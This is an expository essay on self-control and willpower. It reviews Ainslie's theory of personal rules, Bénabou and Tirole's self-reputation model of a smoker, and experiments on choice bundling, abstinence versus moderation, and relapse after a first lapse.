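Two people want to drink less. One decides never to drink, and the other allows herself two drinks a day. The second rule may suit her better if she can keep it, since two drinks might do her little harm. But suppose she wants a third glass at a party. She can tell herself that the glasses are small, that she had only one drink yesterday, that it is after midnight and so a new day, or that three is a reasonable limit. She has to judge these excuses after two drinks. Whichever she accepts, she hasn't clearly broken her rule, so she learns little about whether she will break it again. In terms of the bonus example, q is hardly higher than p, so she drinks the third glass.

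Someone whose rule is never to drink knows that a single glass breaks it. That glass would be strong evidence that she won't keep the rule, which gives her a reason to refuse it. Zero drinks also stands out from nearby limits, as "no gas" does for the rivals in Schelling's example.

Even a rule against ever drinking has to be defended against exceptions. Ainslie imagines an alcoholic who reasons that a drink on New Year's Eve would not make her expect to drink during the rest of the year. That may be true, but she could say the same of her birthday, a friend's birthday, and Saturdays. An exception is safe only if she will not be able to claim it often, and she has to judge this while wanting a drink.

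Ainslie thinks temptation depends less on how near the reward is than on whether a person can find grounds for making an exception. A drinker or drug user could get a supply on most days, but craving often arrives when he has thought of an excuse, so the excuse may cause the craving as much as result from it. Alcoholics Anonymous tells its members to admit that they are helpless against alcohol. On Ainslie's reading, this advice rules out bargaining over particular exceptions, because a member who believes that any drink will end in loss of control sees her whole sobriety at stake in every drink.

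People who want to eat or spend less can't use zero as their limit, because they have to eat and spend something, and no particular diet or budget stands out from the others. Ainslie thinks this helps explain why, in the figures he cites, most smokers quit for good and about half of alcoholics do, but only 5% of overweight dieters keep the weight off for long. The comparison is suggestive at best, because hunger works against weight loss whatever rule a dieter adopts, and the figures come from separate studies of very different people.

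### Why resolve can fail suddenly

If the reason for keeping a rule depends on a forecast, anything that changes the forecast changes the reason. Ainslie describes a dieter facing a tempting dish. She guesses that she will resist, so the benefits of the diet seem likely and she has more to lose by eating. Then she notices a loophole. She might use it and decide afterwards that she had cheated, so the diet seems less likely to succeed. With less to lose, she is more inclined to eat, which lowers her expectations again. Ainslie compares this to a transistor whose output feeds back into its input.

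A small change in what the worker expects can reverse her choice. Suppose she thinks that taking the $500 would raise her chance of later lapses by 20 percentage points. Keeping the rule is then worth about $8 more to her than breaking it. But when she recalls that her car needs repairs this year, the lapse looks less like a precedent, and she lowers her estimate to 10 points. Taking the $500 is now worth about $8 more than keeping the rule, although the money on offer hasn't changed and the repairs may not cost very much.

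A worker who expects to lapse more than 85% of the time even if she holds out today has nothing to gain by holding out, because q can't exceed 100%. A worker who is sure that she would keep the rule at least 85% of the time after a lapse will see no danger in lapsing.

Appetite can add to the instability. Ainslie suggests that a craving makes consumption more likely, and that the likelihood of consumption then strengthens the craving. He expects this to affect people with weak or moderate resolve most. People who aren't trying to abstain keep their appetite fairly well satisfied, and those who are certain they won't give in have no reason to expect a craving to lead to consumption. His evidence is mostly analogy, such as with seasickness, which gets worse when a person looks for signs of it.

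As a result, nobody can predict what a person will do from the rewards on offer alone. Her choice also depends on what she expects of herself, and small events can change that expectation. Ainslie considers this unpredictability an acceptable drawback and even suggests that it is why choices feel free. But it also makes his theory harder to test.

### Resolve, suppression and habit

In 2021 Ainslie separated resolve, the kind of willpower he had been describing, from suppression. Someone who uses suppression avoids looking at the temptation or thinking about its value. The children in Walter Mischel's experiments did this when they distracted themselves while waiting for a better treat. The worker would be doing it if she left the employer's letter unopened. If she relied on resolve, which Ainslie described as "eyes open" self-control, she could read the letter, compare the sums and still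 decide to wait, because she would be counting the later bonuses too.

Suppression takes effort and is hard to keep up for long. A person who stops to ask whether it is still worth the trouble has already begun to reconsider. Resolve takes little effort when the rule is clear. Ainslie cites studies of Orthodox Jewish smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath and have no urge to smoke that day, despite strong urges on other days. Resolve becomes tiring when exceptions are arguable, because the person has to argue the case and worry about being wrong. Ainslie thinks suppression can get someone through a bad few minutes, but resolve has to supply the reason for using it.

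Ainslie argues that the good habits some psychologists recommend as an effortless alternative to willpower are usually old resolutions that the person no longer contests. A person can put on her clothes in a different order tomorrow and lose nothing, but a runner who stays at home because she doesn't feel like running has weakened her habit. If a storm keeps her indoors, the habit survives, even though she may be secretly glad of the excuse. The strength of such a habit depends more on how rarely she has skipped a run without an excuse than on how many times she has run.

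Ainslie gives a similar example from his own life. He puts the things he needs for work by the front door the night before. If he does this only so he can find them, he can change the arrangement whenever he thinks of a better one. If he does it to keep himself from putting off tasks, changing the arrangement makes him uneasy, and he takes the unease as a sign that he has broken a bargain with himself. In the first case his evening and morning selves only need to coordinate, as in Schelling's puzzle about where to meet in New York, while in the second they want different things.

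### Could anything count against the theory?

Ainslie allows that the bargaining may be explicit, as in a vow, or only a vague sense that one will keep doing what one does today, and that it may even happen without awareness. Bulley and Schacter (2021), in *Increasing resolution in the mechanisms of resolve*, object that this makes the theory very hard to disconfirm. They imagine someone who turns down a piece of chocolate simply because she thinks even one piece does enough damage to matter, without making any prediction about her future behavior. Ainslie could still say that she was bargaining with herself without knowing it, and nothing she reported could prove him wrong.

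Ainslie's treatment of one experiment suggests that the worry is fair. The economists Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann had 200 adults do long, boring tasks in two sessions a week apart. Beforehand, participants were asked how much they intended to do, how much they expected to do, and how far they expected the first session to change their estimates for the second. They showed little awareness that they could learn anything from the first session about how they would do in the second. Ainslie replied that nobody had told them to control themselves, so they probably didn't see their stated intentions as resolutions. He may be right, but his reply means that a result that seemed to contradict the theory didn't count against it.

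Bulley and Schacter proposed more specific versions that could be proven wrong. If people predict their own lapses by using memories of past failures to imagine them, then resolve should involve the brain regions that support remembering and imagining. People with damage to the hippocampus, who have trouble imagining the future, should find it hard to begin keeping a rule but might still manage to keep one they already follow. Ainslie replied that he doubted vivid imagining was necessary, since a person need only notice that giving in now makes giving in later more likely. He thought the best hope of observing resolve in the brain was indirect, by looking for people who resist a temptation with less suppression than usual.

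The story of the angel suggests another test, which doesn't rely on self-reports. Experimenters can take people's later choices out of their hands, for example by announcing that a coin toss will decide them. If Ainslie is right, these people should give in to today's temptation more often than people whose later choices are still open. Bulley and Schacter's chocolate refuser should turn down the piece whether or not later choices are open.

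## Why can one lapse undo a rule, and what makes rules too rigid?

Ainslie's smoker has a reason to refuse a cigarette only if smoking it would make her expect to smoke again. But if she already knew how strong her will was, one more cigarette would teach her nothing. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) addresses this problem with an economic model in which people are unsure of their own willpower and judge it by their past actions. Bénabou and Tirole call this belief self-reputation, and a person protects it much as a firm protects its reputation with customers.

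### A smoker's weekend

The model covers two days. Each morning the smoker either smokes as she pleases or tries to abstain. If she tries, cravings arrive in the afternoon and she either holds out or gives in. Her will is strong or weak, and it stays the same on both days, but she feels which it is only when the craving comes.

The amounts below are invented, but they meet the model's conditions.

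| What she does that day | What it brings |
|---|---|
| Smokes from the morning on | 6, at once |
| Abstains in the morning, gives in later | 8, in the future |
| Abstains all day | 14, in the future, less 3 for the craving |

Viewed in advance, abstaining all day is best, with a value of 11, and even trying and failing is better than not trying. But she gives too much weight to whatever is immediate. Bénabou and Tirole represent this by dividing the immediate amount by a number below one. In the morning the number is 0.6, so the pleasure of smoking feels like 10 instead of 6. In the afternoon, the craving feels like 5 if her will is strong and the number is 0.6, or 7.5 if her will is weak and the number is 0.4.

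Sunday is the easiest day to start with because nothing comes after it. Holding out in the afternoon raises her future benefits from 8 to 14, so she holds out if her will is strong and gives in if it is weak. On Sunday morning, an attempt is therefore worth 11 to her if her will is strong and 8 if it is weak, while smoking feels worth 10. She tries only if she thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that her will is strong.

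Suppose her will is weak and it is Saturday afternoon. The craving feels like 7.5 and holding out gains her 6, so she is 1.5 short of a reason to resist. But if she gives in and remembers it the next day, she will know that her will is weak and will smoke from Sunday morning, which would bring her 6 instead of the 8 from another attempt. On Saturday both amounts are still in the future, so she sees the difference without distortion. If λ is the chance that she will remember the lapse, she loses 2λ on average by giving in. She therefore has reason to hold out if λ is at least 75% and she is confident enough to try again on Sunday.

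In general, the weak-willed person can resist only if

c/β − (B − b) ≤ δλ(b − a)

Here c is the cost of the craving, and β is the factor that magnifies it when her will is weak. B and b are the future benefits of abstaining for a full day and for part of a day, and a is the pleasure of smoking from the morning. δ is ordinary discounting from one day to the next, which the example ignores by setting δ to 1. The left side is how far she falls short on the day itself, and the right side is what she expects to lose tomorrow if she lapses.

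The cigarette she smokes on Saturday afternoon doesn't weaken her will. But it shows her that her will is weak, so she sees no point in trying to resist at all on Sunday.

### Why she has to forget how the craving felt

Without a bias toward the present, the smoker would compare 11, 8 and 6 and abstain all day, whatever she believed about herself. The bias also explains why her confidence is worth protecting. On Saturday she wants to try to abstain on Sunday even if she will fail, but she knows that on Sunday morning she will be too ready to give up.

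The model also assumes that she forgets how her cravings felt, because otherwise her conduct would not be evidence about her will. Suppose she held out on Saturday and on Sunday remembered exactly how the craving had felt. She would know that it had felt like 7.5 and that her will was weak, so holding out would have gained her nothing beyond that day.

In *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2001) defend this assumption by arguing that a person learns little by asking how badly she craved yesterday's cigarette, but can usually say whether she smoked it. They cite work by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, who found that people's reports during painful medical procedures differed systematically from their later judgments of the whole experience. People also tend to remember their successes better than their failures. They give the example of Charles Darwin, who immediately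 wrote down any fact that went against his theories because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones.

This evidence shows that people remember feelings badly, whereas the smoker in the model can't remember the strength of her craving at all. Partial forgetting would probably be enough, as long as she still learned something from what she did.

Ainslie observes that Bénabou and Tirole accept most of the implications of his theory but reach them indirectly. He argues that they need to assume imperfect memory only because they use quasi-hyperbolic discounting. With true hyperbolic curves, he says, a whole series of later rewards weighs enough in the present choice to make it a test case, even if people forget nothing.

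The shape of the curve determines how much the later rewards are worth, but it doesn't explain why a lapse should put them in doubt. Ainslie argues that a lapse makes the smoker expect to fail, which leaves her less reason to try, even if she remembers every craving perfectly. But on his account she might also decide on Sunday that Saturday's lapse didn't count, and her expectations would recover. Bénabou and Tirole considered a model of this kind, in which people know their own willpower and face the same choice endlessly. They rejected it because almost any pattern of behavior could then be stable, and because people could talk themselves out of the collapse expected after a lapse. The smoker in their own model can't do that, because she has learned a fact about herself.

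### Confidence, repetition and outside control

A person who is more confident in her will finds it easier to control herself, even if her will is no stronger. If the chance of remembering a lapse is 90% and the smoker begins the weekend at least two-thirds sure that her will is strong, she holds out on Saturday even if it is weak, because not smoking that day keeps her confident enough to try on Sunday.

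At 50% confidence, the stable outcome is for a weak-willed smoker to hold out on Saturday 44% of the time. At that rate, a Saturday with no remembered lapse is just enough to raise her confidence to two-thirds. If weak-willed smokers always held out, she would learn nothing from doing so, and on Sunday she would still be at 50% and would smoke. If they never held out, a clean Saturday would be good evidence of a strong will, and a weak-willed smoker would want to produce that evidence. Below about 23%, she doesn't try on Saturday.

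Repetition strengthens self-control because a lapse puts more at risk when more occasions lie ahead. In Bénabou and Tirole's two-day model, the weak-willed smoker always gives in on Sunday afternoon because no later day remains. They used two days for simplicity and expected the effect to be stronger over more days.

Being forced to behave well can weaken self-control later. Suppose the smoker is 50% confident in her will and a friend takes her cigarettes away on Saturday. She abstains all day but learns nothing about her will, so on Sunday morning she is still at 50% and she smokes. If her friend had left her alone, she would have tried again on Sunday about five times in eight. Judged in advance, the weekend is worth 17 to her with the friend's help and about 18.7 without it. A smoker with very little confidence would do better with the help, because she would never have tried by herself.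 The help makes no difference on Sunday to someone who is already confident. The smoker at 50% will also want her friend to come back on Sunday, so she comes to need more help.

Bénabou and Tirole think this fits Ainslie's observation that children who are restrained mainly by their parents use fewer internal controls when they grow up. It does fit, but it doesn't show that missed chances to test one's will are the cause, because strict parents and their children may differ from other families in many ways.

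The model applies to many of the devices Schelling collected, such as wiring a dieter's jaws shut. They work while in place, but the dieter learns nothing about what she will do when the wires come off.

### When even a strong will should give in

So far, every day has been equally difficult. Suppose instead that one day in ten is hard, perhaps because the smoker is ill or a friend has died, and that the craving then has a strength of 6.2 instead of 3. Holding out on a hard day isn't worthwhile even judged in advance, because it gains her only 6. If she thought only about that day, she would give in even with a strong will, because the craving would feel like 10.3.

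Bénabou and Tirole assume here that a person always remembers a lapse but may not be able to tell afterwards whether the day was really hard. People with strong and weak wills can then settle into four patterns.

| Pattern | Strong will, easy day | Strong will, hard day | Weak will, easy day | Weak will, hard day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | holds out | gives in | gives in | gives in |
| Flexible | holds out | gives in | holds out | gives in |
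| Bright line | holds out | holds out | holds out | gives in |
| Compulsive | holds out | holds out | gives in | gives in |

The flexible rule is usually best, if people can keep to it. Under the bright line, any lapse counts as a sign of weakness, whatever the excuse. This gives a weak-willed smoker a reason to hold out on easy days, but it also makes a strong-willed smoker hold out on hard ones. If she gave in on a hard Saturday, she would take herself for weak and smoke all Sunday, which is worth 6 to her. Trying not to smoke on Sunday would be worth 10.7 on average, because nine days in ten are easy, so giving in would lose her 4.7. Holding out also gains her 6 on Saturday itself, for a total of 10.7, which is slightly more than the 10.3 that the craving feels like. She therefore holds out, even though the craving's actual burden is 6.2, more than the 6 she gains that day.

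The compulsive pattern does the same harm without making weak-willed people more disciplined. Suppose the number for a weak will is even lower, 0.35 instead of 0.4. An ordinary craving then feels like 8.6 to a weak-willed smoker. She gives in even on easy days, because holding out could gain her at most 8 over both days. A strong-willed smoker who isn't sure of her strength still has to hold out on hard days, because giving in would make her look weak-willed to herself.

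If she has little confidence, this is the only pattern that lasts. If she is confident, two patterns can last. She can hold out on hard days because she would otherwise think herself weak, or give in on them because she accepts that anybody would. Each pattern confirms the belief behind it, so she may be stuck in the worse one only because she expects to judge herself harshly.

Bénabou and Tirole apply this to misers, workaholics and people with anorexia. In their model, a miser has the ordinary bias toward the present but fears it so much that he treats every small purchase as a test of his will, so he may seem to care too much about the future. The people most at risk have strong wills but little confidence in them. They would be better off if they forgot their lapses altogether, since they would then have no reason to prove their willpower to themselves. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that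 somebody with anorexia might do better if she could forget about controlling her weight.

They present no data on patients, and anorexia in particular has causes that the model leaves out. They cite psychologists who have suggested that obsessive people may cling to rules because they feel unable to control themselves without them. They also cite an experiment by Kivetz and Simonson in which ordinary people chose between lottery prizes. About a quarter chose a luxury such as a massage or a gourmet meal over cash of equal or greater value, but only 8% chose credit toward their grocery bills over cash. Those who chose the luxury explained that they would have spent the cash on things like rent. They seem to have been committing themselves to a treat that their own rules against spending would otherwise have ruled out.

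Ainslie had already expected willpower to have drawbacks, and his list is longer. He says bargaining with oneself can produce rationalization, defensive denial, circumscribed failures of will and compulsiveness, among other things. Someone who has staked a great deal on a rule has a motive not to notice that she has broken it, and a lapse she does notice does more damage than it would have without the rule. She may then limit the damage by declaring one part of her life hopeless. Ainslie calls this a "lapse district", after the vice districts that some cities tolerate. For example, a man might give up on exercise so that his failures there don't make him doubt his discipline at work.

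Bénabou and Tirole's model can explain most of this. If a person's willpower is the same in everything she does, she learns about her willpower in all of it from any lapse, so a broad rule such as "always finish what you start" gives her more reason to persevere but also more to fear from a lapse. The model is less helpful with another of Ainslie's worries, that people who see each choice mainly as a precedent stop enjoying things for their own sake, because the smoker in the model values her days the same way whatever rule she follows.

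### When is an exception safe?

The smoker would like a rule that excuses her on hard days, but whether it works depends largely on how well she can later tell real excuses from false ones. Suppose her will is weak, the day is easy and she gives in, hoping to remember the day as a hard one. If ν is the chance that she will see through this on Sunday, she loses 2ν on average by lapsing. She needs an expected loss of at least 1.5 to hold out, so the flexible rule works only if ν is at least 75%. The bright line doesn't depend on ν, because she won't accept the excuse even if it is true.

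She also has to be confident in her will already, because she learns nothing about it from an excused lapse. With one hard day in ten, she needs to be about 74% sure of her will to try again on Sunday. That threshold rises to 83% with one hard day in five, and with one in three she would have to be certain. This agrees with Ainslie's advice that an exception is safe only if a person can't claim it often. The reason is that frequent exceptions make the whole attempt less worthwhile.

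Finally, the circumstances have to be bad enough that a strong-willed person would give in too. Otherwise, a lapse is still evidence of a weak will, even if the excuse is genuine. A storm can meet all three conditions for a runner, because storms are rare, she can check the weather report afterwards, and sensible runners stay at home in them. Being tired fails at least the first two conditions.

Excuses that are hard to check affect weak-willed and strong-willed people in opposite ways. A weak-willed person exploits them, and the more confident she is in her will, the more she can do so. Suppose the smoker is 97% sure of her will and can never tell afterwards whether a day was hard. If she accepts that a strong-willed person would give in on hard days, a lapse still leaves her 76% sure, which is enough to try again. If she is weak-willed, she therefore loses nothing by giving in every time.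 This reverses the earlier result that confidence helps. A strong-willed person who distrusts her own excuses allows herself fewer of them and becomes more rigid.

Bénabou and Tirole think researchers could test this prediction by telling participants that a task is hard, or that most people give up on it, and seeing who persists. They admit that true willpower would be difficult to measure, because a person following a rule may behave as if she had more willpower than she does. In 2004, they knew of no study that had directly tested whether personal rules get their force from self-reputation.

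People can make their lapses harder to forget or explain away. Bénabou and Tirole give the example of a diary, which can help even someone who doesn't want to write down her lapses. If she always records her successes, she can read a blank page as a lapse. A false entry would help her only if it were convincing and nothing else reminded her of what she had done. In the original weekend, with confidence at 50% and a 90% chance of remembering a lapse, keeping a diary raises the weak-willed smoker's chance of holding out on Saturday from 44% to 50%.

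Other habits serve the same purpose. Some households keep the money for food and rent in separate envelopes. Anyone can take money from the wrong envelope, but it is hard to do so without noticing. Bénabou and Tirole cite Soman's finding that shoppers remembered their recent spending much better when they had paid by cheque or debit card than by credit card. The wording of a rule matters too. A smoker can easily lose count of "three cigarettes a day", but "one after each meal" ties each cigarette to an event she will remember. Schelling did find loopholes in a rule of that type, however. A vow at New Year or in a religious ceremony may work partly because the occasion makes the vow hard to forget.

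All of this assumes that people can distort their memories but can't simply rewrite them, which might not be true of a mind that could edit its own. Even with ordinary memories, looking back more carefully doesn't always help. Someone who can find an excuse for anything may do better with a rule against looking for excuses at all. If she spends an evening trying to justify herself, she will probably remember it, and can take that as a sign that she had no good excuse.

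## How well do bundled choices and bright lines work when tested?

Thinking about several bonuses together gave the worker a reason to wait, but only if she believed that this year's choice predicted the later ones. Experimenters can remove the need for this belief by forcing a bundle, so that one choice settles every occasion. To test the belief, they have to leave the later choices open and only suggest that today's choice predicts them. Most of the evidence comes from forced bundles, which are easier to arrange, but Ainslie's account of willpower depends on people believing the prediction.

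### One choice for a whole series

Rats choose a larger, delayed reward over a smaller, immediate one more often when each choice brings a series of rewards instead of one. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, gave eight rats two levers. One delivered 25 to 150 microlitres of sugar water at once, and the other always delivered 150 microlitres after three seconds. In some sessions each press brought its reward once, and in the bundled sessions it brought the reward three times in a row, with the same delay each time. When the immediate amount was between a third and two-thirds of the delayed one, the rats chose the delayed reward clearly more often in the bundled sessions. Outside that range, one lever was so much better that bundling hardly mattered.

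Rats presumably don't make resolutions, so this result supports only the arithmetic of bundling. It also leaves open an objection to most of the early work with people. A bundle of three rewards is three times as large as one, and people discount large sums less steeply than small ones. Participants who seem more patient when choosing for a series may therefore be responding to the bigger total.

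Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, removed this difference. They asked 252 American adults online to choose between $500 now and $1,000 later, adjusting the delay after each answer to find the wait that made the two seem about equally good. They also split the same totals into three or nine equal payments. With three, for example, people chose between receiving $166.67 now and twice more at intervals, or $333.33 each time if they waited one interval longer. The last column below applies Mazur's hyperbolic formula to someone who would wait 266 days for a single payment.

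| Payments per choice | Average wait people accepted to double the money | Wait the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266 days | (starting point) |
| 3 | 443 days | about 407 days |
| 9 | 715 days | about 653 days |

People were willing to wait almost three times as long for each payment when they chose for nine at once, although the total was the same. The formula predicted the average answers closely, but it was much less accurate for individuals. The standard deviation of the gap between a person's answer and the prediction corresponded to a factor of about seven with three payments and about nine with nine payments. Some of that scatter may come from the quick questioning method, which allowed only 32 possible answers between one hour and 25 years.

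Participants spent about six minutes choosing between hypothetical payments and were paid $1.50. Some of the delays were also unrealistic, with the longest option putting the last of nine payments 225 years away. The average answer put it almost 18 years away, which is within most people's lifetimes, and bundles of three had an effect without such extreme delays.

In *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022) asked 302 people who smoked at least ten cigarettes a day to make choices about imaginary money. Half chose between gains, and half between losses. Bundling made both groups give more weight to the larger, later amount, and the effect was bigger for losses. When deciding about a series of losses, people became more willing to accept a small loss now to avoid a larger one later. Bundles of nine did no better than bundles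 of three. Stein and colleagues suggest that a programme for smokers might do more by adding up the harm of continued smoking than by adding up the benefits of quitting. They did not test this, because they recorded choices about money and not how much anyone smoked.

In ordinary life, nobody can impose a bundled choice like this. A doctor can't offer a patient one choice that settles every cigarette for the next nine years. If she could, the patient would need little willpower, because he could not lapse.

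### When later choices stay open

Kirby and Guastello tried both methods in 2001. In one of their experiments, people chose once a week for five weeks between a small amount of food soon and a larger amount later. When the first choice fixed all five, more people were willing to wait for the larger amount. In another condition, people remained free to choose each week, but Kirby and Guastello told them that their present choice was the "best indication" of how they would choose every time. This also made people more patient about food. Its effect on choices about money was weaker and, according to Stein and Madden, not statistically significant.

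The suggestion makes today's choice look like a stronger sign of later choices without changing the sums or dates. If Ainslie is right, that alone should make people wait more often.

Ten years later, Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues, in *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling*, repeated the comparison with 30 smokers and 30 non-smokers, who made four choices about money two weeks apart. They expected smokers to benefit more, reasoning that non-smokers already think of such choices as a series. They told some participants that people often keep making the same choice they made first, but that they themselves would be completely free to choose differently. Smokers who heard this were significantly more patient. This is about the closest anyone has come to testing recursive self-prediction directly, but the study included only a few dozen people.

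Few other studies have tested bundling. Scholten, Scheres and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, reviewed 151 experiments on ways to make people more patient about money. Only four tested bundling, and three of those found an effect.

The wording of the suggestion has also drawn criticism. In the 2015 doctoral thesis *Regulation of Choice Behavior*, Schuhr objects that Kirby and Guastello presented a doubtful claim to participants as fact. A person's first choice may not be the best predictor of their fifth. Experimental economists try hard not to mislead participants, because people who expect to be misled may stop taking instructions at face value. Participants might also take the suggestion as a hint about the answer the experimenters want. The wording used with the smokers is milder and probably true, but it could still work as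 a hint.

It would help to know whether the suggestion changed participants' forecasts of their own later choices. If it works as Ainslie thinks, the participants whose forecasts changed most should also have become the most patient. If someone became more patient without changing their forecast, that would suggest they were only being polite to the experimenter.

### Choices side by side, for real money

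Schuhr avoided the suggestion and paid people. He had 266 students at Georgia State University choose between a sum soon and a larger sum 28 days later. The smaller sums ranged from $10 to $300 in most sessions, and the interest for waiting ran from 5% to 500% a year. Some students saw one choice at a time. Others saw two or three similar choices in a row, spaced 35 days apart, and in some sessions the computer forced them to answer all of them the same way. A die roll picked one row of each student's answers, and Schuhr paid it on the dates the student had chosen. To limit the cost, he paid rows with sums of $100 or more only one time in ten.

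Students who saw several choices together took the larger, later sum in the first choice more often than students who saw only one choice. Schuhr also estimated the shares of choices that fitted exponential discounting, which is steady and produces no change of mind, and hyperbolic discounting. Seeing choices together raised the exponential share by 31 percentage points, but forcing the answers to match lowered it by 33 points, cancelling the gain.

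That last result is strange, because the rats and the online participants became more patient when one choice settled the whole series, as the formula predicts. Schuhr takes it as a sign that seeing choices as a series works differently from being committed to a series. He may be right, but that doesn't explain why the forced bundle failed. His measure may be part of the reason, since a person can discount at a steady rate and still be very impatient.

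Another puzzle is that seeing the later choices made the students who were free to mix their answers more patient about the immediate one. They made all their choices on the same screen, so they didn't have to guess what they would do later. A hyperbolic discounter in that position should take the quick money now and commit to waiting afterwards, as the worker with the bonuses was tempted to do. Perhaps the students wanted to be consistent, or found it easier to answer a whole row the same way. Either would count as bundling, but fear of setting a bad precedent can't explain the result, because they settled the later choices at the same time.

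Three years later, *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?* (Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues, 2018), which Schuhr co-wrote, reported strong support for bundling from what appears to be the same experiment. Ainslie also worked on the rat and smoker studies and helped design Schuhr's experiment. The theory would be better supported if more of its evidence came from people with no stake in it. Stein and Madden's result is the best such evidence, but it concerns forced bundles of hypothetical money.

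### Quitting, cutting down and drinking less

Laboratory choices last a few minutes or a few weeks. Trials with smokers and drinkers follow people for months or years, but they compare treatments that differ in other ways besides the rule.

In 2016, Nicola Lindson-Hawley and colleagues published a trial in which they randomly assigned 697 smokers either to stop abruptly on a chosen day or to cut down by three-quarters over the two weeks before that day and then stop. Both groups received nicotine replacement and support from a nurse. Four weeks after the quit day, 49% of the abrupt group were still not smoking, compared with 39% of the gradual group. After six months, the figures were 22% and 15.5%.

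This result fits Schelling's belief that zero is easier to enforce than a ration, but it doesn't test that belief directly, because both groups had the same rule of smoking nothing from the quitting day onwards. They differed only in the two weeks before it, when the people trying to cut down may have been discouraged by missing their targets or may have got used to negotiating. The advantage of stopping at once also doesn't seem to be general. In 2019, Lindson and colleagues pooled 22 trials with more than 9,000 smokers and found almost no difference in long-term quitting between people who cut down first and people who stopped at once.

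Drinking offers a better comparison, because some people can drink moderately for life. In the early 1970s, Mark and Linda Sobell taught 20 men in a California hospital to drink in moderation. They reported that over the next two years these men did better than 20 similar patients who had received the hospital's usual treatment, which aimed at abstinence. In 1982, Mary Pendery and colleagues traced the men taught moderation and wrote in *Science* that only one was still drinking moderately and that four had died of alcohol-related causes. The Sobells replied that Pendery had left out the comparison group, in which six men had died. Neither rule worked for many of these patients, and with 20 men in each group the difference in deaths could easily be due to chance.

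Martha Sanchez-Craig and colleagues ran a cleaner trial in 1984, randomly assigning 70 people with less advanced drinking problems to aim for abstinence or for controlled drinking. Both groups cut their drinking from about 50 drinks a week to about 13, and two years later there was no reliable difference between them. Most of the people assigned to abstain rejected that goal from the start.

In every trial of this kind, experimenters can randomize the advice people get but not the resolutions they make. Someone who rejects advice to abstain doesn't treat a glass of wine as a breach of her own rule, so what she does next is little evidence of how such rules work. If experimenters instead compare people who chose abstinence with people who chose moderation, the groups will also differ in things like how much they had been drinking and how badly they wanted to stop. In 2021, Jonathan Henssler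 and colleagues pooled 22 studies of more than 4,000 patients, and the few randomized trials among them showed no clear advantage for abstinence or moderation.

Alcoholics Anonymous and related 12-step programmes set the clearest bright line, which is total abstinence. Wang and Monterosso (2025) point out in *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* that these programmes do better than other treatments at producing abstinence. A 2020 review by John Kelly and colleagues found that about 42% of people in 12-step treatment stayed completely abstinent for a year, against 35% in other treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. The treatments had about the same effect on how heavily people drank. A programme that asks only for abstinence can be expected to look best when researchers count abstainers. Members also get regular meetings, a sponsor and sober friends,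 any of which might help them more than the rule does.

These trials give drinkers with severe problems some reason to prefer abstinence, while those with milder problems may do as well with a limit they accept. The trials don't show that a bright line works better than a looser rule for people in general, which Ainslie's reasoning about the third glass might lead one to expect.

### Rules with a few exceptions built in

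A rule can be strict and still allow exceptions if it fixes their number in advance. In 2017, Marissa Sharif and Suzanne Shu tested this with what they called an emergency reserve. They asked people to complete 35 tedious online tasks a day for a week. One group's goal was to do this on all seven days, and another's was to do it on five. A third group had a goal of seven days, with two emergency days they could skip if needed.

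The five-day goal and the seven-day goal with a reserve require the same amount of work, but 53% of people with the reserve reached their goal, compared with 26% of those with the five-day goal and 21% of those with no slack. People seem reluctant to use up a reserve when they might need it more later. If they do have to miss a day, they have not broken the rule, so they have less reason to give up.

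A reserve of two emergency days is harder to stretch than a limit of two drinks a day, because a person knows exactly how many days she has used. It also avoids the problem of checking excuses in Bénabou and Tirole's model, because she never has to decide whether a reason was good enough. A third missed day clearly breaks the rule, just as a first cigarette does for someone who has quit.

The result may not carry over to temptation, because an emergency cigarette could revive a craving, whereas missing a day of dull work doesn't make the work more attractive the next day. The tasks also lasted only a week. A reserve that runs for years would need a rule about when it refills, and a person who wanted a cigarette badly enough would start to argue about that rule.

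### After the first lapse

Ainslie agrees with Bénabou and Tirole that one lapse can lead a person to abandon a rule by changing what she expects of herself. The psychologists Alan Marlatt and Judith Gordon had already described a similar pattern in people recovering from addiction, which they called the abstinence violation effect. Someone who breaks a vow of abstinence feels guilty, blames the slip on a lasting fault in herself and loses confidence that she can abstain. She then goes back to regular use, even though the slip was small.

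There is some evidence that self-blame after a slip contributes to relapse. In 1987, Susan Curry, Marlatt and Gordon found that smokers who relapsed after a first slip blamed it more on lasting and general faults in themselves than smokers who slipped and recovered. But someone who has gone back to a pack a day may remember her first cigarette as proof of weakness because of what followed. In 1996, Saul Shiffman and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by giving handheld computers to people who had just quit, so that they could record their reactions soon after a lapse. Guilt, self-blame and loss of confidence at that moment did little to predict who would relapse.

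Relapse might be driven by the drug rather than by beliefs about oneself, if a first drink sets off a craving that the drinker can't control, as Alcoholics Anonymous teaches. Marlatt and two colleagues tested that idea in 1973 by asking 32 heavy drinkers and 32 social drinkers to taste and rate some drinks. They told half of the people that the drinks contained vodka and the other half that they were plain tonic water. Half of each of these groups actually got vodka. Both heavy and social drinkers drank more if they thought the drinks contained vodka, and whether the drinks really did made no reliable difference.

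At least in a laboratory, and after a small amount of alcohol, the heavy drinkers' belief about their drink mattered more than the alcohol itself. This counts against the idea that any alcohol must lead to uncontrolled drinking. But it can't show why a person who has broken a vow carries on, because the drinkers were not trying to abstain and so had no rule to break, and because the abstinence violation effect concerns a person's beliefs about themselves.

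Wang and Monterosso describe an experiment that models a lapse with two people instead of one. Pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game Ainslie compares to the dealings between a person's successive selves. Once both players were cooperating, the experimenters falsely told them that the other had defected. After one such report, players defected more often, and cooperation took many rounds to recover. When the players had been defecting, a false report that the other had cooperated changed their behavior for only one round.

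Comparing a broken resolution to a betrayal between two players assumes, without showing, that people respond to both in the same way. A player whose partner betrays her has good reason to protect herself, but a smoker who lapses has no partner to protect herself from. The smoker also knows more about her own reasons than one player knows about another's, and she may forgive herself faster than she would forgive a stranger.

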